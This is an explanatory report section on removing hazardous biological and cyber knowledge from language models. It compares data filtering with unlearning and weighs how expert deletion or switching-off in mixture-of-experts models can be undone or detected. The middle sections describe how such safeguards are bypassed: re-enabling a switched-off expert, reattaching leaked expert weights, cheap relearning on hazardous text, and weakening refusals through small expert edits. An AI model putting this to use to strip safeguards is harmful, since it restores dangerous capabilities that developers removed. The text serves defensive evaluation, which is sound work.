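In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained dense models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats, or about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods tested for comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

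That last result is the most useful comparison with REX, whose Qwen3.5 model recovered about 60 per cent of its lost score during ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the models and fine-tuning data differ, but it fits the explanation that REX's RMU step hides knowledge that was already in the model.

Several experiments have measured how many tokens a model needs to relearn what it lost:

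| Experiment | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, by Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 to 92 million after filtering |
| Medicine, with filtering of documents | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU |
| Medicine, with filtering of single tokens | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU |
| Medicine, by Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

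The first row comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). That paper also tested SGTM, which directs biology text into a few reserved neurons and attention heads during pre-training and then sets those neurons and heads to zero. Undoing SGTM took 92 million tokens, as many as undoing the stricter of the paper's two data filters. The two middle rows come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The last row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered the data and also interrupted pre-training with steps of gradient ascent on the unwanted subject.

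Filtering was more durable than unlearning in every comparison, but its advantage ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Relearning is not expensive in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts one full relearning run at about ten hours on an H200 chip, or $50. At the same hourly rate, one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs would cost about $170. An attacker also needs suitable text and the skill to use it.

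Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the sensitive data, the filtered models learned much of the subject from the other half, reaching a loss that an ordinary model would reach after 85 per cent of its training. For GRAM the figure was 60 per cent, probably because once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text also changes mainly that module. Methods that collect knowledge in one place may therefore work better than filtering when labels are imperfect.

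Neither approach stops a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### The same restoration in different hands

Exact restoration requires the original weights of everything that changed, whatever the change was for. If the base model is public, a company that finds that fine-tuning made its downloaded model harmful can copy the base experts back. Any user can do the same to remove a safeguard that a developer added by fine-tuning those experts. Researchers have also shown that small changes to individual experts can weaken a model's refusals.

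What a user needs in order to recover removed knowledge depends on what the developer has published.

| What the developer has published | What it takes to recover the knowledge |
|---|---|
| The original model and a safer version | The original weights, which anyone can download |
| Only a version with an unlearned expert | Further training, possibly on unrelated text |
| A version with the expert switched off | A change of settings |
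| Only a version with the expert deleted | Relearning, or a leaked copy of the expert |
| Only a model trained on filtered data | Relearning from hazardous text |

A model with an expert switched off can behave just like one with the expert deleted. Developers switch an expert off by setting its router score to minus infinity, so that the router never selects it. Jin and colleagues compared the two methods in Qwen3.5 and found WMDP cybersecurity scores of 27.8 and 27.9 per cent. Testing a model with prompts therefore cannot show which method was used. But a switched-off expert's weights remain in the model's files, and a user who controls the software can let the router select the expert again. Switching off is a safeguard only while the developer runs the model and users cannot access the weights.

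Deletion protects a released model only if the deleted weights stay secret. REX adds eight experts to the 256 routed experts in each layer of Qwen3.5, so the deleted weights are about 3 per cent of the size of the original routed experts. If they leaked, others could attach them to the public model. Jin and colleagues raised the score from 32.4 to 80.8 by doing this. A developer who keeps the deleted experts for authorised users, such as biosecurity researchers, has to guard them as carefully as a full model.

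Deletion also has to come before the first release. All three models in the REX experiments were already public, so releasing a cleaned version would not keep the knowledge from anyone who can download the original. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that nobody can roll back all copies of a model once its weights are public. FlexOlmo's opt-out for data owners has the same limit, because anyone who downloaded the model before an owner opted out still has that owner's expert.

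This permanence is an advantage for a deployer, because a harmful fine-tune cannot destroy the base weights as long as they remain available. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers delete sensitive modules before releasing open weights, so users would receive a base model without them.

### Finding out which experts changed

A person who has two versions of a model can compare them one tensor (array of weights) at a time:

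1. Check that both versions have the same list of tensors with the same sizes. An additional tensor may be a new expert or a bypass.
2. For each tensor, subtract one version from the other.
3. Measure the size of the difference with the formula from Assembly of Experts.
4. Group the results by layer and expert.

If a developer used SEUF, the weight differences would be zero except in one expert and its router. After ESFT, the differences would be in the selected routed experts. They would be harder to interpret after REX, because training on general text can change any of the original experts.

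A user can check whether a tensor changed without having the other version's weights if the developer publishes a hash of each tensor, which is a short code computed from its contents. A different hash shows that the tensor changed, but not by how much. Converting a model to another number format changes nearly every hash, even if the model had no further training.

The comparison also fails if someone has reordered the experts, or the neurons inside them. Suppose an expert has two neurons with weights of 0.3 and 0.8, and someone swaps them along with their connections to the output. The expert computes the same function, but the weight in each position now differs from the original by 0.5. The investigator has to match the neurons before subtracting, as researchers do when they merge separately trained experts.

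He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RouteMark*, avoid this problem by comparing how routers use experts instead of comparing weights. Their aim is to find out whether someone has reused an expert from another model without permission. They first build a fingerprint for each expert:

1. Run a fixed collection of test inputs for several tasks through the model.
2. Record the average routing score that the expert receives for each task in each layer.
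3. Subtract the average score of all the experts for that task and layer.
4. Add up the results over the layers and apply the softmax, which gives the expert's preference for each task.

The third step gives a detailed table of scores, which the fourth summarizes. If an expert's totals for three tasks are 2, 0 and 0, its preferences are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. An expert with no particular task would have a preference of about 0.33 for each.

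RouteMark compares two experts' score tables by the angle between them and their preferences by how far the probabilities differ, then averages the two results. It treats a suspect expert as reused if it closely resembles one expert in the original model and none of the others, and as new if it resembles all of them about equally. In tests reported by He and colleagues, this worked even after the experts were fine-tuned, pruned or reordered, and it did better than methods that compare weights or activations.

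The experiments used merged versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, with experts trained on eight image datasets, including ones of traffic signs and handwritten digits. Those tasks are easy to tell apart. The router in these models sets one mixture of experts for a whole task, while the router in an MoE language model chooses experts for each token. Routing in language models can also change a lot during fine-tuning, so a fingerprint taken before fine-tuning might no longer match.

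Comparing routing can suggest where an expert came from, but routing can stay the same after someone changes what the expert computes. Comparing weights reveals that change if the investigator has the original. A developer who has deleted a hazardous expert and kept a private copy could use both comparisons to check whether a published model contains it, but not whether a user has reattached it on a private computer.
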